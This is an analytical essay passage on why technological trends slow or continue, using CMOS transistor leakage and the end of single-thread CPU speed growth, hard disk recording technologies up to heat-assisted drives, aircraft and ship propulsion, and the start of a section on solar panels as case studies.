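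A transistor turns on at its *threshold voltage*. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slower. Below the threshold, an energy barrier blocks most electrons, but heat gives some enough energy to cross, and a lower threshold lets more of them through. At room temperature, even in an ideal transistor, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts increases this leakage tenfold. In real transistors, according to the National Research Council, a tenfold increase took a reduction of about 100 millivolts.

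When threshold voltages were around 800 millivolts, leakage was negligible. Lowering them to 400 millivolts multiplied leakage by about 10,000, and lowering them by another 200 millivolts would multiply it by a further 100. By the 90 nm generation, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's total power. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltage fell in proportion to feature size from the mid-1990s until the 130 nm generation, at about 10 volts per micrometre, and then hardly fell at all. At that ratio, a 45 nm chip would have run at 0.45 volts.

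Cooling the chip would reduce the leakage, but for most computers the refrigeration would cost more than it saved. New insulators and transistor shapes reduced other leaks but did not remove the 60-millivolt limit. Engineers knew about the limit thirty years before it stopped the trend. They could not have calculated the date from the formula, because the date depended on how low the thresholds went and how much leakage designers would accept.

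### An earlier power crisis

Chipmakers had run into a heat problem before, in the 1980s, but that time a successor technology was available. In the early 1980s, most processors used circuits that drew power even when idle, and the total grew with every transistor added. CMOS circuits, invented in 1963, avoided most of that waste. They were slower at first, but Horowitz and colleagues estimate that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar one built with the older circuits. The saving was so large that chipmakers could keep the supply at 5 volts for four generations, instead of lowering it with each generation as Dennard's rule prescribed.

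The industry used up much of that advantage by raising clock speeds faster than transistors alone allowed. A processor's *clock* sets how many steps it takes each second. Designers divided the work into shorter steps, cutting the clock cycle from 60–90 basic gate delays in the late 1980s to 12–25 in 2003–2004. Because transistors were also getting faster, clock frequency roughly doubled every generation instead of rising 1.4-fold. Power per area rose 30-fold, even though voltages were by then falling roughly as Dennard had prescribed.

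Clock speed therefore had two sources of growth, and both dwindled at about the same time. Even if lower voltages had kept the heat under control, further cutting the work done in each cycle would not have been worthwhile.

### Intel's change of course

In May 2004, Intel cancelled two single-core processors planned for 2005, Tejas for desktops and Jayhawk for servers, according to The Register's *Intel to 'ditch' Pentium 4 core after Prescott* (2004). An Intel spokesman told eWeek that faster progress on dual-core chips had made the two processors unnecessary. But in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, Intel's president, Paul Otellini, attributed the "right-hand turn" to heat and said that Intel could not sell desktop processors that used 150 watts. The National Research Council puts the practical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts.

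Later that year, Intel also dropped its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, as CRN's *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors* reported. The maximum switching speed of transistors kept rising even after the industry gave up on higher clock speeds, according to *Transmission Engineering as a route to Subthermal Switching* (2015). A 2009 industry roadmap projected that the clock rates of the fastest processors would double at most once a decade.

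The speed of a single *thread*, a sequence of instructions that a processor carries out in order, had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years on a standard benchmark. According to *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), Bill Dally of the chip company Nvidia predicted that growth would slow to 19% a year, then said it had turned out closer to 5%. Over a decade, 50% annual growth makes a program 58 times as fast, 19% makes it 5.7 times as fast and 5% only 1.6 times. Dally's figure is a rough one from a presentation. *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* attributes the benchmark's later gains mainly to compilers, the programs that translate software into machine instructions. Compilers could by then spread some of the work across parallel hardware, so part of the measured growth did not come from running one thread faster.

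### More cores

A *multicore* chip has several processors, or cores, that each run their own thread. This saves energy because faster cores use more energy to do the same work. After adjusting for improvements in manufacturing, the Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as Intel's earlier 486 processor but used 23 times as much power. On average, power use grew in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73. If that relationship holds for smaller changes, two cores that are each half as fast as the original do the same total work with about 40% less power (2 × 0.5^1.73 ≈ 0.6).

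The saving is available only if the software can divide its work between cores. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting increase in speed as

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n),

where p is the share of the original running time that can be divided and n is the number of cores. If 90% of a program can run in parallel, four cores make it 3.1 times as fast and 64 cores make it 8.8 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before. If only half can run in parallel, the maximum is two.

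Suppose that chipmakers double the number of cores every two years without changing their speed. A program that can do 90% of its work in parallel would run 69% faster when the number of cores goes from two to four, but only 12% faster when it goes from 32 to 64. Even a perfectly parallel program would run only 100% faster with each doubling, whereas the old trend made all programs about 125% faster every two years without anyone rewriting them.

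Doubling the number of cores also becomes harder without lower voltages. At a fixed voltage and frequency, power per area still grows 1.4-fold each generation, as the table shows. A chip already at its cooling limit has room for twice as many cores in the next generation but can run only about 1.4 times as many at full speed. The National Research Council therefore expected multicore chips to reach the power limit within a decade as well.

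Amdahl's law is less restrictive when people use additional cores to solve larger problems. A finer weather simulation, for example, adds mostly work that many cores can share, so p rises. But this doesn't help someone who wants to solve the same problem faster.

### Graphics processors and specialised chips

Graphics processors take parallel work much further, with large numbers of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different data. This suits calculating the colours of millions of pixels, and also the many multiplications in a neural network. Other chips are designed for a single task and can leave out whatever it doesn't need. The National Research Council compared chips from similar manufacturing generations and found that those built for one application were roughly a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors.

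Specialised chips had offered such advantages for decades, but general-purpose processors used to catch up quickly. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) reports that general-purpose performance per dollar grew by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by less than 10% a year after 2008. A specialised chip's tenfold advantage lasts about six years at 48% annual growth but 24 years at 10%, so the slowdown left far more time to recover the cost of designing the chip, typically $20–50 million around 2011.

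Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a "fast lane" of applications with specialised chips and a "slow lane" of those without. Buyers who switch to specialised chips take away money that would have paid for better general-purpose ones. But switching to a specialised chip gives mostly a one-time gain. Once designers have removed the unnecessary parts, further progress again depends on better transistors, better designs or more chips.

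### Which trend ended

The answer depends on the trend metric:

| Metric | Before the change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubling about every two years | Still exponential in 2018 |
| Clock frequency | Doubling about every generation | At most one doubling a decade (2009 forecast) |
| Single-thread speed | Over 50% a year | About 5% a year (Dally's estimate) |
| General-purpose performance per dollar | 48% a year (2000–2004) | Under 10% a year (2008 onwards) |

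When Intel gave up its 4-gigahertz chip, its chief executive, Craig Barrett, insisted that Moore's law would continue for at least another 10–15 years, as The Economist (2004) reported. He was largely right about transistor counts. Manufacturers could keep adding transistors because they stopped raising clock speeds and left parts of the chip idle. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted, which would be true if clock speeds had kept rising.

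Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, objects to judging computing by any single metric. He argues that when one line of improvement slows, engineers find gains elsewhere, for example by stacking parts of a chip or moving memory closer to the processor. This is a fair description of computing as a whole, but it makes the claim that trends survive hard to refute, because people can usually find a metric that is still rising. Kurzweil's measure, instructions per second per $1,000, can add up the work of many cores, so his chart could show steady progress while a program that needs one fast core barely improved.

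Single-thread speed is thus a clear example of a trend that ended because no successor arrived, which supports premise 2. Researchers have long had candidates. *2D Canonical Approach for Beating the Boltzmann Tyranny Using Memory* (2025) lists laboratory transistors that need far less than 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold, including one that needs only 2.3. But a replacement must also carry enough current to switch quickly. In 2011, the National Research Council judged that transistors based on quantum tunnelling, one of the main candidates, might be much slower than CMOS for that reason. The 60-millivolt limit still constrains conventional transistors more than twenty years after Intel cancelled Tejas, even though the semiconductor industry's research workforce grew over that time. This is some evidence for premise 5, although nobody has measured how much of the industry's research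 effort went into finding a new kind of switch.

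## A successor that came late: recording technologies in hard disks

Chipmakers never found a new kind of switch that would restore the growth of single-thread speed. Disk makers did find a successor to their recording technology, which heats the disk with a laser during writing, but it entered volume production only in 2025, about fifteen years after growth in storage density had slowed. The hard disk industry, which Christensen studied in his work on S-curves, therefore shows what happens to a trend when engineers know the likely successor but have to wait for it.

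### How a disk stores a bit

The trend metric is *areal density*, the number of bits per square inch of disk. It equals the bits per inch of track times the tracks per inch of radius (*2014*, a Computer History Museum page on storage milestones). IBM's first disk drive, the RAMAC of 1956, had 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch.

The recording layer of a disk consists of magnetic grains a few nanometres wide, separated by thin non-magnetic boundaries. Each grain has two stable directions of magnetisation. The write head, an electromagnet just above the spinning disk, records a bit by magnetising a group of neighbouring grains in the same direction. The read head later detects the magnetic field from that group.

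### Small, stable and writable

To store more bits per inch, engineers have to shrink the bits, and this brings three requirements into conflict. Dieny, Chshiev and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of intergrain spin transfer torques due to huge thermal gradients*, express them in three formulas:

signal-to-noise ratio (in decibels) ≈ 10 × log₁₀(N)

K × V > 40 × k_B × T

switching field ≈ 2K / M

N is the number of grains in a bit. Grains have irregular edges, so a bit made of only a few has a ragged outline and gives a noisy signal. *Electrically controlled Heat Assisted Magnetic Recording in Intercalated 2D Magnets* (Rodriguez, Qi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number needed at about ten. Smaller bits therefore need smaller grains.

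The second formula is the condition for a grain to keep its direction for ten years. V is the grain's volume, K is its anisotropy (how strongly each unit of volume resists a change of direction), and k_B × T is the typical thermal energy at temperature T. The expected time before a grain flips grows exponentially with K × V, so halving the volume and changing nothing else would cut that time from ten years to less than a second.

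They can compensate with a material of higher anisotropy, but writing to it takes a stronger field, given by the third formula, where M is the grain's magnetisation and a small correction is left out. Halving a grain's diameter at the same thickness quarters its volume, so K and the field needed to write must both be four times as high. No known material lets a write head produce more than about 2.4 tesla. According to *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014), heat first became a noticeable problem at 35 gigabits per square inch (Gb/in²), with grains just under 10 nm wide.

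### From coils to lasers

| Technology | In products from about | Density at the time (Gb/in²) | What it improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive heads | 1956 | 0.000002 | – |
| Thin-film heads | 1979 | 0.008 | Size of the head |
| Magnetoresistive heads | 1991 | 0.1 | Reading |
| Giant magnetoresistive heads | 1997 | 3 | Reading |
| Perpendicular recording | 2005 | 130 | Stability and writing |
| Shingled tracks | 2013 | 600–900 | Writing on narrow tracks |
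| Heat-assisted recording | 2025 (in volume) | 2,100 | Writing on very stable grains |

An inductive head writes and reads with the same coil. As the disk turns, the changing magnetic field produces a small voltage in the coil, and smaller bits produce a smaller voltage. Thin-film heads worked the same way, but manufacturers deposited the coil in layers, much as chipmakers build chips, so the heads could be smaller.

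Magnetoresistive heads added a separate reader whose electrical resistance changes with the magnetic field. The giant magnetoresistive version, which went on sale nine years after physicists discovered the effect, used a stack of thin layers whose resistance changes much more. Both heads made weak signals readable, which allowed smaller bits, but neither made grains more stable or easier to write. Dieny and colleagues also credit better readout electronics with cutting the number of grains per bit from about 100 to about 10.

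Until 2005, the magnetisation lay along the track. In *perpendicular recording* it stands upright, and a soft magnetic layer under the grains draws the head's field down through them. The stronger field can write on material of higher anisotropy. The roadmap reports that perpendicular recording and more uniform grains raised density twentyfold from 35 Gb/in² without smaller grains. However, Dieny and colleagues give a later grain diameter of about 6 nm, which suggests some shrinkage. If grain size stayed constant, the twentyfold rise left each bit with a twentieth as many grains. Engineers could not repeat that reduction, because a bit with far fewer than ten grains is too noisy.

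Shingled drives write wide tracks that partly overlap, like roof tiles, and read the narrow strip of each that is left uncovered. Because the tracks are wide, the write head can stay large enough to produce a strong field. But rewriting one track damages the next, so the drive has to rewrite a whole group of tracks. Seagate, one of the three remaining disk makers, expected shingling to increase density by up to 25% (Lee, 2026, *Seagate sets 5TB hard drive target for next year*).

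*Heat-assisted magnetic recording* (HAMR) uses grains of an iron-platinum alloy whose anisotropy is too high for any head to write them at room temperature. A laser and a metal antenna heat a spot a few tens of nanometres wide to 400–500 °C, where the grains almost lose their magnetism. A field of 0.5–0.8 tesla can then set the direction of their magnetization as they cool. The whole process takes no more than a few nanoseconds. HAMR eases the conflict between stability and writability because the grains need to be stable only when cold and writable only when hot.

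### Growth by period

*Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003), an IBM paper, plots areal density from the RAMAC onwards and marks the new heads on the curve. Two later IBM presentations continue the series. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn) gives the highest density in products as 380 Gb/in² in 2008 and 1,100 Gb/in² in 2016. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) gives about 2,130 Gb/in² for 2025.

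| Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 50% | Computer History Museum |
| 1971–1991 | about 25% | Computer History Museum |
| 1991 to late 1990s | 60% | Grochowski and Halem |
| Late 1990s to 2003 | 100% | Grochowski and Halem |
| 2003–2008 | roughly 40% | Calculated from both IBM series |
| 2008–2012 | roughly 18% | Calculated from the later IBM series |
| 2012–2025 | 8.5% | Lauhoff and Shahidi |

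At 100% a year, density grows about a thousandfold in a decade. At 8.5%, it little more than doubles.

Thin-film heads arrived in the middle of the 25% period and did not visibly speed up growth. Both generations of magnetoresistive heads did, although the Computer History Museum partly credits the first acceleration to better disk coatings and electronics. The magnetoresistive heads therefore count as switches, and thin-film heads don't, if a switch means that improvement speeds up again. But the industry has made no switch since 1956 if the term requires a new physical principle for storing data, because every drive still stores its bits in magnetised material.

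Perpendicular recording is harder to judge. Density grew from about 70 Gb/in² in 2003 to between 100 and 130 in 2005, or 20–36% a year, just before the change. From 2005 to 2008 it grew 43–56% a year. That looks like a new S-curve starting as an old one flattened, but the early figures are rough. Any revival was also short, and growth never returned to the 100% a year seen around 2000.

Forecasters had expected much higher densities. In 2005 *Scientific American* named the expectation that density would more than double every two years "Kryder's law", after Seagate's chief technology officer, Mark Kryder (The Register, 2014). Doubling every two years from the 2012 level would have brought density to about 67,000 Gb/in² in 2025, some thirty times the actual figure. Grochowski and Halem were more careful, writing in 2003 that growth "must surely slow" from 100%, but also that every past limit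 projected for magnetic recording had proved wrong.

### Why growth slowed

The slow years fall between perpendicular recording and HAMR, as one would expect if perpendicular recording was nearing its limit. By 2013, Seagate was describing about 1,000 Gb/in² as the theoretical limit of magnetic storage, and products reached that density in 2014 and 2015. Later products went well past it without HAMR, but progress was much slower. Trantham (2024), of Seagate, said that capacity per disk had taken nine years to double with perpendicular recording, or 8% a year. Tom's Hardware reported that manufacturers partly compensated by putting more disks into each drive, which raises the drive's capacity but not its density.

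The main rival explanation is that flash memory, which stores data as electric charge in chips, took away the customers and profits that would have paid for research. Flash density grew by 31% a year between 2012 and 2025, and the quantity of flash shipped by 32%, compared with 12% for disks. *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) reports that the disk's share of all storage shipped fell sharply from 2008 until 2024. This decline matches the slowdown well.

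But the causation could also run the other way, since disks lose customers to flash faster when they stop improving. Profits are a better test of whether a shortage of money slowed progress in disks. Seagate earned $2.9 billion on revenue of $14.9 billion in 2012, and Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*, describes 2012 to 2015 as glory days, when flash drives were "a blip" in large organisations' storage. Yet Fontana and colleagues found that density grew by only 7% a year from 2013 to 2016. The slowdown was already under way in these profitable years, so a shortage of money can hardly have caused it.

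Flash may still have lengthened the delay, because companies fund research based on expected sales as well as current profits. Patterned disks, another proposed successor, store each bit in a single manufactured magnetic dot. Dieny and colleagues report that these disks worked well in the laboratory at several thousand Gb/in², but that nobody knew how to make them cheaply and that competition from flash made their commercial future uncertain.

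Mergers in 2011 and 2012 left Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba as the only hard disk makers, which could also have weakened the pressure to innovate. Disk makers don't publish what they spent on each successor, so the size of these effects is unknown. The limit of perpendicular recording explains the start of the slowdown better than either effect does.

The hard disk case supports premise 2, that trends need successors to arrive in time, but less strongly than single-thread speed does, because density still rose almost threefold between 2012 and 2025, mostly through incremental research on the old technology.

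### Heat-assisted drives in 2026

In March, Seagate (2026) announced that it was supplying drives of up to 44 terabytes (TB), its second generation of HAMR products, to two large cloud companies. The drives hold 40 TB with conventional tracks and 44 TB with shingled ones, according to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*. Particle.news' *Seagate Starts Shipping 44TB Mozaic 4+ HAMR Drives* gives their density as about 2,500 Gb/in², 17% above the 2025 figure. By July, HAMR drives made up 40% of Seagate's shipments of high-capacity drives for data centres, as 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026) reported.

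One year's jump could reflect the timing of a product launch, so capacity per disk over several years is a better guide. Seagate's best conventional-track drives went from 2.4 TB per disk in 2023 to 4 TB in 2026, or 19% growth a year. That is more than double Seagate's growth rate under perpendicular recording, but still about half the industry's rate between 2003 and 2008.

The other two makers have moved more slowly. Western Digital planned to ship a 40 TB drive without HAMR in the second half of the year, using shingled tracks and a different form of energy assistance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers*. That is only about 10% less capacity than Seagate's 44 TB HAMR drive. Toshiba was still preparing drives of around 30 TB in October, Shilov (2026) reported in *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom*.

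Buyers have gained less than the density figures suggest. Demand from AI data centres is so strong that Seagate has committed most of its data-centre capacity through 2028 and is raising prices. An analyst on its October earnings call noted that Seagate's cost per terabyte used to fall by 15% and was now falling by a mid-single-digit percentage (鲍, 2026, *希捷电话会*). The company blamed suppliers' higher component prices. Someone tracking cost per terabyte could conclude that the trend has slowed further in the same year that density growth recovered.

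Seagate plans to ship 50 TB drives in 2028, with 5 TB per disk. In 2024 it had forecast that density for 2027. The delay would lower average growth in density from 2023 to 16% a year, instead of 20%. Its longer-term goal is 10 TB per disk, which would take roughly 5,700 Gb/in². To fit ten grains into each bit at that density, the grains would have to be about 3.5 nm apart, centre to centre. In the HAMR disks that Dieny and colleagues described in 2017, the distance was 9 to 10 nm.

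*Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026) lists the obstacles. Very small grains lose some of their magnetisation and anisotropy, and the temperature at which they become writable varies more from grain to grain. The read sensor also has to shrink, which depends on lithography and makes its signal noisier. Proposed remedies include arranging the grains in a regular pattern, which may be a step towards patterned disks, and using recording layers that store more than two states in the same spot.

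## Switching before the limit, and stopping: aircraft and ship propulsion

Disk makers had to wait years for their successor technology while growth in density slowed, but aircraft engineers already had a jet flying in 1939. That same year, a piston-engined aeroplane set a speed record that no other piston-engined aeroplane beat for thirty years. Jets went on to more than quadruple that speed. Their record has stood since 1976, even though engines capable of much higher speeds have flown in tests.

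### Why propellers fail near the speed of sound

The tip of a propeller blade travels forwards with the aircraft and circles the hub at the same time. Its speed through the air is therefore

tip speed = √(flight speed² + rotation speed²).

The tips of a 3-metre-wide propeller turning 1,400 times a minute circle at 220 metres a second. If the aircraft flies at 755 km/h, the tips move through the air at 304 metres a second, about nine-tenths of the speed of sound at ground level. At 1,000 km/h the tips are supersonic while the aircraft is still subsonic. Shock waves then form on the blades, adding drag and reducing thrust. Slowing the rotation helps only up to a point, because the tips also move forward with the aircraft. According to the encyclopedia article *Jet engine*, engineers were beginning to recognise this limit before the Second World War. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history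 of the American government's Langley laboratory, says the fastest aircraft first had such problems in about 1939.

Flying faster also took disproportionately more engine power. Air resistance grows with roughly the square of speed and the power needed to overcome it with the cube, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) reports that engine power rose tenfold between the mid-1920s and the mid-1940s, from 350 to 3,500 horsepower, while speed only doubled, from about 320 to 640 km/h.

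A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas through a nozzle. The reaction to the jet pushes the aircraft forwards, as Buckingham explained in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, an early American government report. On its way out, the gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor. The compressor has rotating blades too, but the intake slows the air before it reaches them. According to Law's *SR-71 Propulsion System* (2013), air reaches the front of the engine at 0.3 to 0.5 times the speed of sound, however fast the aircraft flies.

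At low speeds, however, a turbojet wastes most of its energy on the air it leaves behind. The share of the jet's energy that goes into moving the aircraft is roughly

2 / (1 + jet speed / flight speed).

A turbojet with an exhaust speed of 2,160 km/h has a propulsive efficiency of 24% when the aircraft flies at 300 km/h and 59% at 900 km/h. A propeller pushes more air more slowly, which makes it far more efficient at 300 km/h. A turbojet would therefore have been a poor engine for the aircraft of the 1920s.

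### The speed record

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 41 |
| 1920 | Nieuport-Delage 29V | Piston | 313 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet | 3,530 |

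The official airspeed record rose by about 5% a year from 1920 to 1939 and 6.5% a year from 1945 to 1965, but by only 6% in total from 1965 to 1976. This Day in Aviation's *28 July 1976* reproduces the official file, which lists the SR-71's speed as the current absolute record.

The top speed of piston-engined aircraft did level off. In 2017, a heavily modified wartime fighter reached 855 km/h, only 13% faster than the Me 209 had flown 78 years earlier. The Tupolev Tu-114, an airliner whose turbines drove propellers, flew at 877 km/h in 1960, which suggests that the propeller limited speed more than the piston engine did.

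The plateau since 1976 applies only to piloted aircraft that burn their fuel in outside air. The X-15, a piloted rocket plane that carried its own oxygen, had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. A forecaster who drew Hetman's envelope curve for speed would have moved on to rockets and seen no plateau at that point.

Popular accounts of aircraft propulsion often get the last type of engine wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations, ending with the ramjet, with a limit of about 3,500 km/h. A ramjet has no compressor and uses its forward motion to compress the air. The SR-71 had Pratt & Whitney J58 engines, which the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), the body that certifies aviation records, puts in its turbojet group (FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*).

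The mistake is understandable, because the J58 worked partly like a ramjet at high speed. Abernethy (2004), in *More Never Told Tales of Pratt & Whitney*, recalls calculating in the winter of 1957–58 that the engine as designed would never reach Mach 3. The front of the compressor would stall from too little airflow, while the rear would choke. He solved this by sending some of the air around the rear of the compressor and straight into the afterburner, which burns extra fuel behind the turbine. This increased the airflow by 22% and the thrust of the installed engine by 47%. He called the resulting engine a "partial ramjet".

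At Mach 3.2, according to Law, the inlet provided 54% of the thrust, the engine itself 17% and the exhaust ejector 29%. These shares describe where air pressure pushed the aircraft forwards, but the energy still came from burning fuel, and the compressor kept turning.

Ramjets can exceed 3,500 km/h, since the uncrewed Lockheed X-7 reached Mach 4.31 with one in the 1950s. The official speed record since 1906 includes only one change of propulsion principle, from propellers to jets. Incremental research on the turbojet then raised the record 3.6-fold.

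### Looking for a successor early

The historian Edward Constant called the turbojet's starting point a *presumptive anomaly*. Science predicted that the old technology would fail in future conditions, or that a different system would do much better. Engineers normally look for a new technology after the old one has failed at something, but in this case, Constant wrote, "No functional failure exists; an anomaly is presumed to exist".

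As De Liso and colleagues retell his account, aerodynamics became a mathematical science in the 1920s, and researchers who began studying supersonic speeds concluded that propellers would stop working normally as aircraft approached the speed of sound. The fastest aircraft of the time could reach about half that speed, and piston engines were still improving quickly. Two inventors nevertheless developed turbojets independently, and the first jet aircraft flew on 27 August 1939 (*The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006), four months after the Me 209 set its record.

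The turbojet is evidence against the idea that a switch has to wait until the old technology is exhausted. In Olsson's model, radical innovation is worthwhile only once incremental work has used up most of the existing opportunity, but the turbojet's inventors started well before that point. Their engine didn't take the official record until 1945, when propellers were close to their limit. Olsson could therefore be right about when an industry adopts a successor, even if he is wrong about when people start looking for one. The turbojet also shows how a successor can arrive in time, as premise 2 requires, since people began work on it while the old trend still looked strong.

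But scientists can also predict a limit that isn't there. From 1964 to 1983, IBM worked on a computer built from Josephson junctions, switches made of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. Superconductors carry current without resistance, but IBM's had to be kept close to absolute zero with expensive liquid helium. The company hoped for computers up to 100 times as fast. De Liso and colleagues see a presumptive anomaly here too, because physicists were warning by the 1970s that semiconductors would soon plateau. Semiconductors kept improving, and IBM dropped the project about twenty years before clock speeds stalled.

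The prediction about propellers was better founded than the one about silicon, because the speed of sound is a fixed number that engineers could compare with the speed of a blade tip, whereas the limit of silicon chips depended on how far engineers could improve materials and manufacturing. De Liso and colleagues hesitate to call IBM's project a failure, because a computer that D-Wave delivered in 2013 uses Josephson junctions. But the project came far too early to replace silicon in ordinary computing. Historians are more likely to remember the presumed anomalies that turned out to be real, so the turbojet probably makes this kind of foresight look more reliable than it is.

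### Why the record stopped in 1976

Air heats up when an aircraft's intake slows it down. The temperature it reaches, in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), is approximately

outside temperature × (1 + 0.2 × M²),

where M is the Mach number. At the SR-71's record altitude of 80,600 feet, the outside air is normally at about 221 K, or −52 °C. At Mach 3.29 the formula gives 700 K, or 427 °C. In FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016), the record's pilot explains that 427 °C was the highest temperature allowed at the compressor, and that he reached it at about Mach 3.29. At Mach 4 the air would have been at about 655 °C.

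The engine had therefore reached a technical limit, but the rest of the aircraft apparently had not. With new engines, the airframe could exceed its known top speed, according to *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* (Altman, Newdick and Rogoway, 2026). Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds* reports that several pilots flew the SR-71 faster outside the sanctioned record attempts, so the official record understates what the old engines could do.

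A possible successor is the *scramjet*, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns. This avoids much of the heating that comes from slowing the air down. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A used a scramjet to reach 10,870 km/h, three times the SR-71's record. But a rocket had to bring it up to speed, and its engine ran for only about ten seconds.

Few customers would pay for such speeds. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, and each burned about 8,000 gallons of fuel an hour while cruising. Joersz recalls that people were always calling the aircraft too expensive and asking why the Air Force still flew it. The Air Force made the record flights partly to keep public attention on the aircraft. It also briefly considered a flight around the world, but that would have looked wasteful during the fuel crisis of the mid-1970s.

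Airlines had even less use for speed. Concorde, which flew at about 2,000 km/h, left service in 2003 and has had no successor. Today's airliners fly below the speed of sound. The United States cancelled its own supersonic airliner before it flew. Abernethy says the government blamed noise and pollution, but the real reason was that the engine was badly matched to the airframe. He is not a neutral source, because he had worked on the losing engine bid.

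Development of high-speed aircraft has resumed, mostly with uncrewed vehicles. *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Hermeus's uncrewed Quarterhorse first broke the sound barrier in May. The company hopes its next version will exceed Mach 2, a speed that fighters reached in the 1950s. Stratolaunch's Talon-A, an uncrewed rocket plane that can fly at Mach 5, has made more than ten flights, according to *Double digits! Air-launched 'Talon A' hypersonic vehicle notches big flight milestone* (Wall, 2026). NASA may also be preparing to fly an SR-71 for the first time since 1999, according to *SR-71* (Σταύρου, 2026).

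The lack of a complete successor is some evidence that technology caused the plateau. Ramjets and scramjets don't work at low speeds, so an aircraft that takes off from a runway also needs a turbine engine and a way to switch smoothly between the two. Trevithick describes a practical engine of this kind as "something of a holy grail". But weak demand helps explain why nobody has finished one. In 2022 the US Air Force ordered a hypersonic prototype under its Mayhem programme, which then ran into budget trouble and other problems. Nobody knows how soon a combined engine would have arrived if governments or airlines had kept paying for faster aircraft after 1976.

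Single-thread computing speed and air speed fell off their trends for different reasons. After 2004, computer buyers still wanted faster processors and the industry kept spending on research, but no successor restored the old growth. With air speed, much of the demand disappeared, even though test vehicles showed that more speed was possible. A chart of the trend metric would look similar in both cases, so telling technical exhaustion from an end of demand also requires knowing whether research spending continued. Premise 2 is therefore incomplete, because a trend needs someone willing to pay for the successor as well as someone able to invent it.

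### Sail, steam and diesel

Steamships offered a large improvement that many customers wanted. In *From Sail to Steam*, Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau (2025) studied nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915. They estimate that steam cut travel times by 61–70%, making voyages about 2.6 to 3.3 times as fast. The effect was larger in winter.

Sailing ships didn't disappear at once, and gave their name to the *sailing-ship effect*, in which an old technology improves because a new one threatens it. *Predicting one type of technological motion?* (2019) illustrates the effect with two performance curves. When the old technology responds to the threat, the new one overtakes it later and at a higher level of performance. De Liso and colleagues call the effect the opposite of a presumptive anomaly, in which the expected failure of the old technology prompts the search for a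 new one. They also say IBM's superconducting project may have spurred chipmakers to improve silicon.

In *The Sailing Ship Effect*, Rickard repeats the classic claim that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after steamships appeared than in the previous 300. Even if true, this doesn't show that steam caused the improvement. Nineteenth-century industry was improving materials and tools of all kinds, and growing trade made better ships more valuable, with or without engines. Rickard notes that sailing ships adopted iron hulls after steamships did, but builders could have copied iron hulls because they were useful, without feeling threatened by steamships.

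Historians disagree about whether the effect occurred even among sailing ships. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, examined quantitative evidence and the literature on maritime history and found no sign of it. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, acknowledge his as the only earlier quantitative study of the contest between sail and steam. Their own statistical analysis confirms the effect. Damásio and Mendonça, in *Leader follower dynamics in real historical time*, find that the performance of one of the two technologies tended to follow the other's in the later nineteenth century. That pattern could come from competition, but also from copying or changes in trade that affected both.

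The gas mantle came after Edison's electric lamp, which fits the sailing-ship effect, but here too the timing alone can't establish the cause. If the effect is real, fast progress in an old technology can be a sign that a successor is close. Since the evidence for the effect is divided, fast progress doesn't reliably indicate whether a successor is close or far off.

Diesel engines replaced steam on most merchant ships during the twentieth century. They burn fuel inside their cylinders, so a ship needs no boilers and gets more work from each tonne of fuel. The switch did more for costs than for speed, and the fastest ocean liner ever built, the *United States* of 1952, ran on steam. The power a ship needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a ship that sails 10% slower needs about 27% less power and burns about 19% less fuel over the same distance. Most cargo owners prefer the slower,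 cheaper voyage.

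## A long trend within one technology: solar photovoltaics

Solar panels have become more than 99% cheaper since the 1970s, according to MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels* (2025). Manufacturers still make almost all of them from crystalline silicon, the material that dominated at the start. No successor replaced it the way jets replaced propellers, so solar power is the strongest counterexample to premise 2, that long trends lasted because successors arrived in time.

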